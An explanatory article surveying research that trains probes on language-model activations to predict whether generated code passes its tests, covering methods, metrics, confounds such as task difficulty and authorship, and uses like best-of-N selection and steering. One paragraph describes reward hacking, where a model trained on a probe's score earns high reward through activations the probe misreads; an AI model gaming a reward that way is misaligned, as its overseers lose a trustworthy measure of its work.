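# Steering code generation with a model's own internal error-detection signals

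## What does it mean for a model to signal internally that its code is wrong?

Language models often write code that reads well but does not work. As a model writes, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, that the user never sees. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained small classifiers on these values to predict whether a program would pass its tests. Researchers have also tried using such predictions to pick the best of several programs, change the activations while the model is still writing, order a second attempt, or reward the model during training. Most of this work uses short Python tasks and models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, because outsiders cannot read the activations of a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

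Programmers normally check code by running tests. But Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, points out that real projects may have incomplete test suites and loosely written requirements, and that testing many candidate programs takes time and computing resources. Measuring the model's confidence takes less of both. One can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the text it writes (output confidence) or ask the model how sure it is (stated confidence). Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe both as poorly matched to actual correctness, which is the main reason for looking at the model's activations instead.

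### One task, two programs

Consider a task from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released to measure how well models write code. The task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones that sit in even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the numbers 5 and 7 sit in positions 0 and 2. Both are odd, and the answer is 12. With the variable names changed, the core of one model's failed attempt looks like this:

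```python
total = 0
for position in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
    if numbers[position] % 2 != 0:
        total += numbers[position]
```

The loop starts at 1 and moves in steps of 2, so it visits only the odd positions (1, 3, 5 and so on). For [5, 8, 7, 1] the program returns 1. Its only error is the starting position, which should be 0, and it runs without an error message. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) compares this program with the benchmark's own one-line solution. The model CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong program a higher probability than the correct one.

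### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in models of the size at issue here, and passes the vectors through a stack of about thirty layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

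x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

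An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer for one token. A program of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 3,200 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to use. Many use the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole program. Others average over all the program's tokens. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the activation at the end of the task description, before the model has written any code. In the running example, this activation can carry information about the task and perhaps about the model's plan for it, but the model has not yet written the mistaken 1.

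The code also doesn't have to be the model's own. Ribeiro and Devanbu gave their models the task together with a finished program and recorded the activations without letting the models write anything. A score obtained this way is about code the model has read, whoever wrote it. It can still help sort finished programs, but it is weaker evidence that a model detects its own errors.

### What counts as correct

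Training or checking a classifier requires programs labeled as correct or incorrect. Chen and colleagues call a program correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which runs the function on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution would not work, because many different programs can do the same job. The odd-position loop fails on all three examples in the task description, returning 1, 6 and 334 instead of 12, 9 and 0.

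Four benchmarks supply most of the tasks and tests:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks whose solutions call outside libraries such as numpy and pandas.
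- LiveCodeBench, the work of Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, gathers programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

Researchers usually summarize a model's performance on such a benchmark with pass@1, the share of tasks it solves with a single program. They often estimate it by generating n programs per task, counting the c that pass, and averaging c/n over all tasks. For the odd-elements task, Chen and colleagues estimated that a single program from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model has a 0.17 chance of passing. Since about one in six of the model's attempts at this task is correct, a good way of choosing among them would be useful.

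A program can pass its tests without meeting the specification. The correct program and the odd-position loop both return 7 on the list [7, 7], so the loop would pass a test suite made up of such lists. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which ChatGPT had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result into a set, which does not keep the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test for that task. To catch such errors, the team built HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. Vague task descriptions cause the opposite error, where a sensible program fails the tests. One MBPP task asks for the number of squares in a rectangle, and a program can fail because its author read the question differently from whoever wrote the tests.

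A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict whether code passes these particular tests. If the tests are weak, some of the examples labeled "working" contain bugs, and handling the activations more carefully won't correct those labels.

### Building a direction

A classifier of this kind is a probe. It sits outside the model and leaves the model's own computation alone; Klassert takes up an older comparison with a thermometer. The simplest probe is a single direction in the space of activations. One collects activations for programs that pass and for programs that fail, averages each group, and subtracts:

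v = mean of passing − mean of failing

This v is the correctness direction. To score a new program with activation h, one projects h onto v, which measures how far h reaches along it:

score(h) = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose that three tasks, A, B and C, each come with one passing and one failing program, and that the activations are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

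| Task | Passing | Failing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 6) | (3, 2) | (2, 4) |
| B | (4, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, −3) |
| C | (6, 3) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

So v = (2, 1), with length √5, or about 2.24. The two programs for the odd-elements task were not used to build v. Suppose the one-line solution has the activation (5, 1) and the odd-position loop has (3, 3). The one-line solution, which is correct, scores (2×5 + 1×1)/2.24 = 4.9, higher than the loop's score of (2×3 + 1×3)/2.24 = 4.0.

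The odd-position loop could easily have ranked first instead. Suppose the first entry tracks correctness and the second tracks only program length. In tasks A and C the passing program was longer, so v partly reflects length. The loop is longer than the one-line solution, and if its activation were (3, 6), it would score 5.4 and rank first. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of subtracting means, because v retains any systematic difference between the two groups, including differences in variable names and coding style.

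Principal component analysis is an alternative. It subtracts the mean from the differences in the last column and finds the direction in which the remainders vary most, called the first principal component. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so one uses labelled examples to decide which end stands for "correct". If correctness accounts for most of the variation, the method isolates it and discards the rest. In the table, however, the correctness entry shifted by exactly 2 in every pair, so subtracting the mean removes it. The differences become (0, 3), (0, −4) and (0, 1), and the first principal component is (0, 1), which measures only length. On this measure, the odd-position loop scores 3 and the correct solution scores 1. The example is extreme, but it shows why two reasonable methods can extract quite different directions from the same data.

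Logistic regression uses the labels more directly. It fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for passing programs and near 0 for failing ones. For the table, weights proportional to (10, −1) separate the groups perfectly: the passing programs get 44, 40 and 57, and the failing ones 28, 17 and 39. They also rank the odd-position loop below the correct solution in both of its versions, since they give almost no weight to length.

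The drawback is a greater risk of overfitting. When activations have more entries than there are training programs, a linear classifier can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Choosing the layer can also lead to overfitting, and Ribeiro and colleagues used one part of their tasks to build the direction, another to pick the layer and a third to test the result.

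### Measuring the signal

The standard measure of a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen working program above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUC can be misleading when tasks differ in difficulty, because a probe can get one without being able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. For example, nine of ten attempts at an easy task might pass, but only one of ten at a hard task. A probe that ignores the code and gives every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1 would have an AUC of 0.90. There are 100 ways to pair a passing attempt with a failing one. The probe ranks 81 of these pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half.

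Within-problem AUC removes this advantage by comparing only attempts at the same task, so the probe just described would score 0.5. In the odd-elements task, where all the programs try to add up the same numbers, a probe has to distinguish a loop starting at 1 from one starting at 0 to score higher.

### Readable, used, useful

If a probe does well on within-problem AUC, the information is readable, meaning that someone outside the model can use its activations to predict test results. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes code, or that changing the activations would improve the code. A signal can predict an outcome without affecting it, as a thermometer reading can predict whether a pond will freeze.

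*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, notes that an external probe may recover an answer from a hidden state without showing that the model's remaining layers can recover it too. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, recommends following a probe with a causal test: overwriting or erasing part of an activation and observing the output. In the running example, one could erase the component along v just before the model writes the loop's starting point and check whether the probabilities of 0 and 1 change. If they don't, the model was not using that component at that point.

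Even an intervention that changes the output may not improve it. Its usefulness depends on its correction rate, the share of failing programs it fixes, and its corruption rate, the share of working programs it breaks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and both rates are 10 percent, the intervention fixes 4 programs and breaks 6, so the model then solves only 58 tasks.

### Four ways to use the signal

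Selection, usually called best-of-N, requires the least of the internal signal, since the information only has to be readable. The model writes N programs for a task, the probe scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Because all the candidates answer the same task, the relevant metric is within-problem AUC.

Retrying also leaves the activations unchanged. If a program's score falls below a threshold, the system discards the program and has the model try again, perhaps before it has finished the first attempt. A single threshold has to work across many tasks, so scores must be comparable between tasks. The second attempt must also have a fair chance of success. If the probe responds mainly to difficulty, the system will keep retrying tasks the model cannot do.

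Activation steering changes the model's computation as it writes code. It replaces an activation z with z + αv, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where α sets the steering strength. The vector v may be a correctness direction or come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Gating applies steering only when the probe's score passes a threshold, and is meant to avoid changing programs that would have worked anyway. Besides a readable signal, steering needs later layers to respond to the added vector in a way that fixes more programs than it breaks.

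The last use of a probe's score is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many programs and training makes the kinds that earned a high reward more likely. The score could replace test results where no tests exist. But training changes the model's activations, so a probe that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate. Training also favours whatever raises the score, which may be working code or activations that the probe misclassifies as a sign of working code. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

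## How well, and how early, can activations tell working code from broken code?

If a system can predict that a program will fail before the model writes it, the system can skip the attempt. But a prediction made that early is based on less information, because the code doesn't exist yet. Researchers have trained probes on activations from points ranging from the end of the prompt to the last token of the finished program.

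### Before the first token

The earliest reading comes from Carlo Di Cicco's *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which uses activations from before the model writes any code. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. It attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved 178, about 40 percent, on the first try. For each task, Di Cicco ran the model on the prompt alone and saved the last prompt token's activation in each of the top eight layers. Di Cicco labeled each task by whether the program the model then wrote passed its tests.

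With 444 examples of 2,560 numbers each, overfitting is the main danger. The pipeline first rescales every entry to the same mean and spread. It then uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions that account for 95 percent of the variation, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This leaves two choices open, the layer and the strength of the penalty. Choosing whichever pair did best on the test tasks would inflate the result, so Di Cicco used nested cross-validation:

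1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks.
2. Split the remaining tasks into five parts. For each combination of layer and penalty, train on four parts and score the fifth, until every part has had its turn.
3. Refit the best combination on all the remaining tasks, and score it once on the tasks set aside in step 1.

The average AUC over 50 random splits was 0.881. The 95 percent interval is ±0.008, but all the splits use the same 444 tasks, so the uncertainty about new tasks is larger.

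Prompt length alone predicts the outcome with an AUC of 0.657, so a probe might simply be measuring length. To check, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 entries from the number of prompt tokens and subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUC fell to 0.842. Three more flexible models given only the prompt length did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the probe's success.

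But prompt length is only one sign of a hard task. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard contest problems, and a model's activations could distinguish a simple string exercise from a difficult graph problem without containing any information about the program the model will write. Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the difficulty level, which would have been a tougher test than prompt length. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting which answers would run too long.

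A probe on the prompt can't tell whether a particular program works. The same prompt always produces the same activation, so every attempt at a task gets the same score, and the probe's within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. Codex had a 0.17 chance of solving the odd-elements task, so the best possible prompt probe for Codex would output 0.17 for both the odd-position loop and a correct program. Such a probe could still help decide which tasks to send to a stronger model. Activations taken after the model has written the code differ between attempts, so a probe trained on them can in principle tell the two programs apart, although it may still rely on how hard the task is.

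Di Cicco also wanted to know whether activations shift in a characteristic way when the model repairs a failed program. After each failure the model tried again, up to four times, with its previous code and the error output added to the prompt. Of the 266 tasks it had failed, it solved 14 on the first repair, five on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. The 14 successes on the first repair are far too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so the question remains open. The model never solved 92 percent of the tasks it had failed, even with the error output, so most of them were probably beyond its ability, and an estimate of difficulty predicts that kind of failure best.

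### While the model writes

Klassert measured how the signal changes as the answer gets longer. Four recent open-weight models each wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, and a classifier received the final layer's activation at one token. All the attempts at a task stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. The first token of code comes after any explanation or reasoning that the model writes beforehand. The AUCs were:

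| Model | First token of answer | First token of code | Last token of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 |

Most of the signal is present at the first token. With GPT-OSS-20B, almost all of the improvement comes before the code starts, and the code itself adds 0.001. Nemotron-3-Nano gains the most from the code, about 0.06.

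These AUCs are weak evidence of how well a probe can choose between attempts at one task. The test set has about 211 tasks with up to ten programs each. For Qwen3-Coder, that gives roughly 880,000 pairs of a working and a failing program, of which at most 5,275, or 0.6 percent, come from the same task. A probe could order every same-task pair wrongly and its AUC would hardly change. The improvement between the first and last token may come from the later probe judging the program or from it estimating the task's difficulty better, and an AUC over all pairs can't distinguish the two.

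Results were much weaker on BigCodeBench, where the AUC at the last token of code ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Klassert points to the benchmark's short instructions and its reliance on outside libraries. A narrower spread of difficulty could have the same effect. The thesis also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that are real with the share of real passes that the probe finds. The best F1 score is 0.96, for Nemotron-3-Nano on LiveCodeBench, but 87 percent of the programs in that dataset pass, so always predicting a pass would score 0.93.

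Seeing every token gave a probe little or no advantage over seeing one, even though an error can occur anywhere in a program. Klassert tested an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, on the activations of all tokens from the start of the code. On LiveCodeBench it did worse than the best single token for all four models, by 0.01 for Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, 0.04 for Olmo and 0.11 for Nemotron. On BigCodeBench the differences were mostly small, and a few slightly favored the LSTM.

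### Finding the faulty line

A programmer who knows that the odd-position loop is wrong still has to find the faulty line. Training a probe to find it requires labels for which lines are wrong, and test results don't provide those. Klassert had a second model repair each failing program with as few edits as possible, kept the repairs that passed the tests, and compared them with the originals. If a repair changes `range(1, ...)` to `range(0, ...)`, that line is labeled wrong and the others right. In a manual check of 100 examples, nearly 90 percent of the labels matched the actual bug.

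Finding the wrong lines in a mix of working and failing programs was much harder than judging whole programs. It was easier when the program was already known to fail. In the best setting, the three lines with the highest risk scores included a wrong one in 81 percent of failing programs. How much this means depends on how many lines are wrong to begin with. In Qwen3-Coder's failing programs, 42 percent of lines are labeled wrong because some repairs rewrote large parts of the code, so three lines picked at random would often include a wrong one. In GPT-OSS-20B's failing programs, 17 percent of lines are labeled wrong.

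*Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PtTrust, a system designed to need very few labels. It uses only the activation at the end of each line. PtTrust trains a sparse autoencoder on about 280,000 of these activations from existing code, including code with deliberately swapped or deleted lines. A small classifier then learns from 368 Python examples to rank lines by risk. The tests covered tasks absent from those examples, such as translating programs between Python and Java.

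The baseline was output confidence, averaged over the tokens in each line. For Code Llama 34B on the translation tasks, the line that PtTrust ranked riskiest contained on average 22 percent of the program's faulty tokens, compared with 4 percent for output confidence. The gap was smaller on code editing, at 35 percent against 26. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on Java repairs, output confidence did better, with 25 percent against 19 for PtTrust.

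PtTrust's scores help rank lines within a program, but they are a poor guide to whether the program works. Huang and colleagues describe its verdicts on whole programs as the best of the methods they compared. But by their own error counts, always predicting the more common outcome on the editing tasks would be right 59 percent of the time for Code Llama and 69 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder. PtTrust reached 59 and 63 percent.

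*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the connections between features. The team replaced the feed-forward part of each layer of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, a network that imitates that part's output with a small number of active features. They then calculated how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token, which gave them an attribution graph with features as nodes and contributions as weighted links. For each line of code, they summarized the graph in numbers such as its size, how densely its nodes connect and how much influence passes through the most central ones. A classifier built from decision trees used these numbers to predict whether the line was correct.

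The AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while the best measure of output confidence reached only 0.51, 0.58 and 0.56. But the labels came from GPT-4o, which was told to mark every line after the first violation as wrong. In the odd-position loop, the two harmless lines below the `for` statement would count as errors. This makes later lines more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever they contain. A graph probably grows as the model reads more text, so its size may reveal the line's position. The AUC also rose from about 0.80 for 10-line programs to nearly 0.92 for 30-line programs. He and colleagues interpret this as a strength on complex code, but position would produce the same rise. They don't report how well the line number alone would predict the labels.

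Classifiers trained on one language barely worked on another, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.62. He and colleagues also describe a binary search in which the model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`. Switching off one feature made the model write the correct line. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often switching off features fixes broken code or breaks working code.

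### After the program is finished

Work on finished programs began with *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025). Five code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval (1,825 tasks from existing software projects). The probe was a small neural network that took as input the last layer's activation at the last token of the answer. It took about a minute to train and 0.6 milliseconds to assess each program.

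On new tasks from a benchmark it had trained on, the probe was right about 73 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the model. Classifiers based on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two smaller models that received only the code's text, were right 64 to 75 percent of the time. The activations may therefore contain something that the code's text doesn't, but the probe also had an advantage because activations can carry information about the task description, which the classifiers didn't receive.

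Accuracy fell when Bui and colleagues trained the probe on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. They attribute the drop to the benchmarks' different prompt templates. The probe was 65 percent accurate for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, but 79 percent of that model's HumanEval programs pass, so always predicting a pass would have been more accurate. This was also true for Magicoder 7B, where the probe was 56 percent accurate and 73 percent of programs pass. The probe beat that constant guess by 5 to 13 percentage points for the other three models. On DevEval, the probe was most accurate for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, at 86 percent, but 88 percent of that model's programs fail, so always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate.

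A second model that reads the code is a strong alternative to the probe. Bui and colleagues asked o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether each program was correct. On HumanEval it was right 93 to 97 percent of the time, perhaps partly because that benchmark had been public for years. On the new tasks from a familiar benchmark it was right 75 to 86 percent of the time, which mostly erased its lead over the probe, and the probe costs less to run.

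This probe also seems to rely partly on task difficulty. Bui and colleagues had the models sort the HumanEval tasks into five levels, from very easy to very hard. The probe did well on easy and hard tasks and worst on medium ones, where its F1 score was about 0.60, compared with 0.75 on easy tasks. A probe that detected only difficulty would show this pattern, since it could predict a pass for easy tasks and a failure for hard ones but would have to guess in between. Still, the probe could detect more than crashes. Its F1 score was 0.82 on programs that run but return a wrong answer, as the odd-position loop does.

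### Across the steps of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands, using the results to decide on its next step. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of problems from real software projects. A typical run had 52 steps but only two edits.

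After each edit, the researchers checked four properties of the program:

- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes all the tests
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether a test that used to pass now fails

Each token the agent wrote then received the labels of the latest edit, and a logistic regression was trained to predict those labels from the activations. The AUC for predicting whether the code passed all the tests was 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna on both benchmarks. Training on one benchmark and testing on the other lowered the AUC by about 0.05 for Qwen3.6 and somewhat more for Laguna. On SWE-bench Verified, where more than 92 percent of the parsing labels were positive, it was hard to predict whether the code parsed (AUC below 0.60).

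Before the agent's first edit, though, three of the four labels can't vary, because the agent hasn't fixed or broken any tests yet and the program still has the fault the agent is supposed to repair. A probe could get an AUC above 0.5 just by detecting whether the agent has started editing. Agents also run tests as they work, so an activation may carry a test result that the model has just read. Silva and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.50, which rules out a fault in the procedure but not either of these explanations.

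The more striking claim is that activations predict edits the agent hasn't made yet. Silva and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the program's state up to 50 steps later, and call the distance over which this works the latent programming horizon. For Laguna, the AUC for passing all the tests developed as follows:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
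| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The values at step 0 differ from the 0.73 above because this test needs long runs and leaves out the last 50 steps of each.

This may not be foresight. Each run has so few edits that the program is often unchanged 25 steps later, and in those cases a probe that detects whether the current code works will also predict the later state correctly. A probe that detects task difficulty would also have an AUC above 0.5 at any distance, because an agent is more likely to end up with working code on an easy task. A better test would use only activations with an edit between them and the predicted state, and would compare attempts at the same task.

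### Which scores can be compared

| Study | Model | Data | Moment of reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | End of prompt | AUC 0.88 |
| Klassert | Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | First token of answer | AUC 0.86 |
| Klassert | Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | Last token of code | AUC 0.90 |
| Klassert | Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | Last token of code | AUC 0.68 |
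| Klassert | Best setting | LiveCodeBench, failing programs | Each line | Wrong line in top three: 81% |
| Huang and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | Code editing | End of each line | Faulty tokens in top line: 35% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | Each line | AUC 0.80 |
| Bui and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | New tasks, same benchmark | Last token of answer | Accuracy 79% |
| Bui and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Trained on MBPP, tested on HumanEval | Last token of answer | Accuracy 65% |
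| Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | During the run, current program | AUC 0.77 |
| Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | During the run, 25 steps ahead | AUC 0.55 |

The safest comparison is between Klassert's two LiveCodeBench rows for whole programs, which use the same model and answers and differ only in which token was used. The two Laguna rows are comparable in the same way. Di Cicco's result is close to Klassert's first-token result, which is encouraging because the model, task selection and classifier were all different. Because of those differences, the 0.02 gap between the two results is not meaningful.

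The two line-level percentages measure different things, since one is a share of programs and the other a share of faulty tokens. The AUC from He and colleagues is for individual lines, which another model labelled, so it isn't comparable to an AUC for whole programs. Accuracy depends on how many programs pass, so the accuracies from Bui and colleagues should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the same answer. None of the scores in the table is a within-problem AUC.

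## Does the probe read correctness or something correlated with it?

Working and failing programs differ in more than whether they work. Failing programs come more often from hard tasks, for instance, and they may be longer or have a different style. A probe that learns to separate the two groups can use any of these differences, and a high score doesn't reveal which. Five of them are serious rivals to correctness:

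| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Compare only programs for the same task |
| Program length | Subtract from the activations whatever length predicts, or compare programs of equal length |
| Coding style | Train a classifier on the program's text alone, or rewrite programs without changing what they do |
| Authorship | Use working and failing programs by the same author |
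| Output confidence | Score the same programs by token probabilities, and look at cases where confidence and correctness disagree |

Most of the studies in the previous section scored programs that the model itself had written, so their probes could have relied on task difficulty but not on authorship. Ribeiro and colleagues compare programs by different authors for the same task, which controls for difficulty but means their probe could rely on authorship instead.

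### One choice in four

Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. For each HumanEval or BigCodeBench task, they gave the model four candidate programs, one at a time, and scored each using the correctness direction. Only one of the four was correct, so picking at random would succeed 25 percent of the time.

Building a direction involves several choices, of which Ribeiro and Devanbu had varied only the source of the example programs. The new study varied all of them:

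- the method (subtracting means or principal component analysis)
- the activation (the last token's, or the average over the program's tokens)
- the prompt for building the direction (the task and program alone, a request to consider how correct the code is, or an instruction to write a correct or incorrect program)
- the prompt for testing it (either of the first two, since the instruction would give away the answer)
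- the source of the example programs (the test benchmark itself, a version of MBPP with more tests called MBPP+, or simple synthetic tasks that a language model made up)

With two benchmarks and four models, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

On BigCodeBench, the best configuration chose the correct program in 71 to 77 percent of tasks, depending on the model. It subtracts means, averages over the program's tokens and uses the plain prompt throughout. The 2025 recipe, which uses principal component analysis and the last token, reached 40 to 43 percent. Ribeiro and Devanbu had reported 50 to 56 percent for that recipe, and the new study reproduced their results before switching to prompts in the models' own chat format. The format change probably explains the lower figures.

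The best configuration on one benchmark wasn't the best on the other. With means and plain prompts, averaging over tokens scored 71 to 77 percent on BigCodeBench, compared with 48 to 54 percent for the last token. On HumanEval the last token did better, at 65 to 75 percent compared with 50 to 64 percent for averaging. Only subtracting means did better on both benchmarks.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the example programs. On BigCodeBench, the average over all configurations was 52 percent with examples from the same benchmark, 35 percent with MBPP+ and 22 percent with the synthetic tasks. On HumanEval it fell less, from 50 percent to 43 and 42 percent respectively. For Qwen, the best BigCodeBench configuration dropped from 77 to 16 percent with synthetic examples. A direction with no relevant information would score about 25 percent, so the direction from the synthetic examples must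 measure something that correct BigCodeBench programs have less of than incorrect ones.

An analysis of variance divides the variation in accuracy across configurations into shares for each choice and each combination of choices. On BigCodeBench, the source of the examples accounted for 75 percent of the variation, the way of building the direction for 16 percent and the model for 9 percent. On HumanEval, the shares were 18, 42 and 40 percent. If a model had one general correctness direction, any reasonable set of working and failing programs should lead to roughly the same vector. The large share for the source of the examples on BigCodeBench is hard to reconcile with that idea.

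### Who wrote the correct program

In every task, the correct candidate was the benchmark's reference solution, and the three wrong ones came from other language models. On BigCodeBench, these were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A classifier could therefore solve every task by picking the program that none of these models wrote, without checking whether any of the four works. A direction computed by subtracting means would include any such difference between the reference solutions and the other models' code.

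Authorship leaves traces in code. *CoDet-M4* (2025) describes classifiers that often identified a program's source, which was either a human or one of five language models. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) measured how uncertain a model is about each token of a program. For MBPP solutions, this uncertainty separated human from machine code better when the model was also given the task, as it is in the one-in-four test.

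The 2025 experiment shows signs of the same effect. Ribeiro and Devanbu also ranked the four candidates by output confidence, and the reference solution came first in only 5 to 6 percent of BigCodeBench tasks. In the remaining 94 percent or so, it came second, third or last. Always choosing the candidate at the most common of those three ranks would find the reference at least 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, without using any information about correctness. On HumanEval, the reference stood out less, coming first in 21 to 37 percent of tasks.

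The control is to test the direction on programs by a single author. When Ribeiro and Devanbu used the direction built from BigCodeBench to rank ten of each model's own attempts, it put a working program first slightly less often than a random pick did, for all four models. The differences are small because the models solved so few of these tasks, but the direction's large advantage in the one-in-four test disappeared.

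### Breaking the reference solution on purpose

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to isolate the bug itself. In mutation testing, programmers plant small faults in working code, usually to see whether their tests catch them. Here, the resulting programs, called mutants, served as examples of incorrect code that differ from the correct version in a single place. The procedure had four steps:

1. An automatic editor made one small change to a reference solution, such as replacing a constant, swapping two variables or deleting a statement. It chose from 20 kinds of edit and skipped those that would only cause a trivial type error.
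2. The researchers ran each mutant on the benchmark's tests and kept those that failed. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrote the mutants with different names or structure while trying to preserve their behavior, including the bug.
4. The researchers tested the rewritten copies and kept those that failed in the same way as the original mutant, which left 9,585 and 1,262.

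In the odd-elements task, the reference solution keeps an element if `idx%2==0`. Changing the 0 to a 1 produces a mutant with the same bug as the odd-position loop, but the mutant is still a one-line program with the reference's variable names. A rewritten copy could turn the mutant into a loop without fixing the bug. The mutants control for authorship and most of style, and the copies show whether deliberately varying the style makes the direction more general.

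A direction built from mutants recognized new ones well. It scored the reference above its mutant in 83 percent of BigCodeBench tasks and 72 percent of HumanEval tasks. Guessing would give 50 percent, because each task had only one mutant. But when the same directions had to choose among the four original candidates, isolating the fault gave no improvement on either benchmark. The table shows accuracy on that test, averaged over models, prompts and choice of activation, with all directions built by subtracting means:

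| Source of examples | Author of correct program | Author of incorrect program | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | Benchmark | Other language models | 57% | 53% |
| MBPP+ | Benchmark | GPT-4 | 35% | 44% |
| Synthetic tasks | Language model | Same language model | 22% | 43% |
| Mutants | Benchmark | Benchmark, plus one fault | 20% | 48% |
| Mutants and rewritten copies | Benchmark | Benchmark, partly rewritten by Qwen | 19% | 49% |

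The HumanEval column suggests that the signal does not depend entirely on authorship. The mutants contain no difference in authorship, yet the direction built from them picked the reference almost twice as often as guessing would. Using independent attempts by other models added only 5 points.

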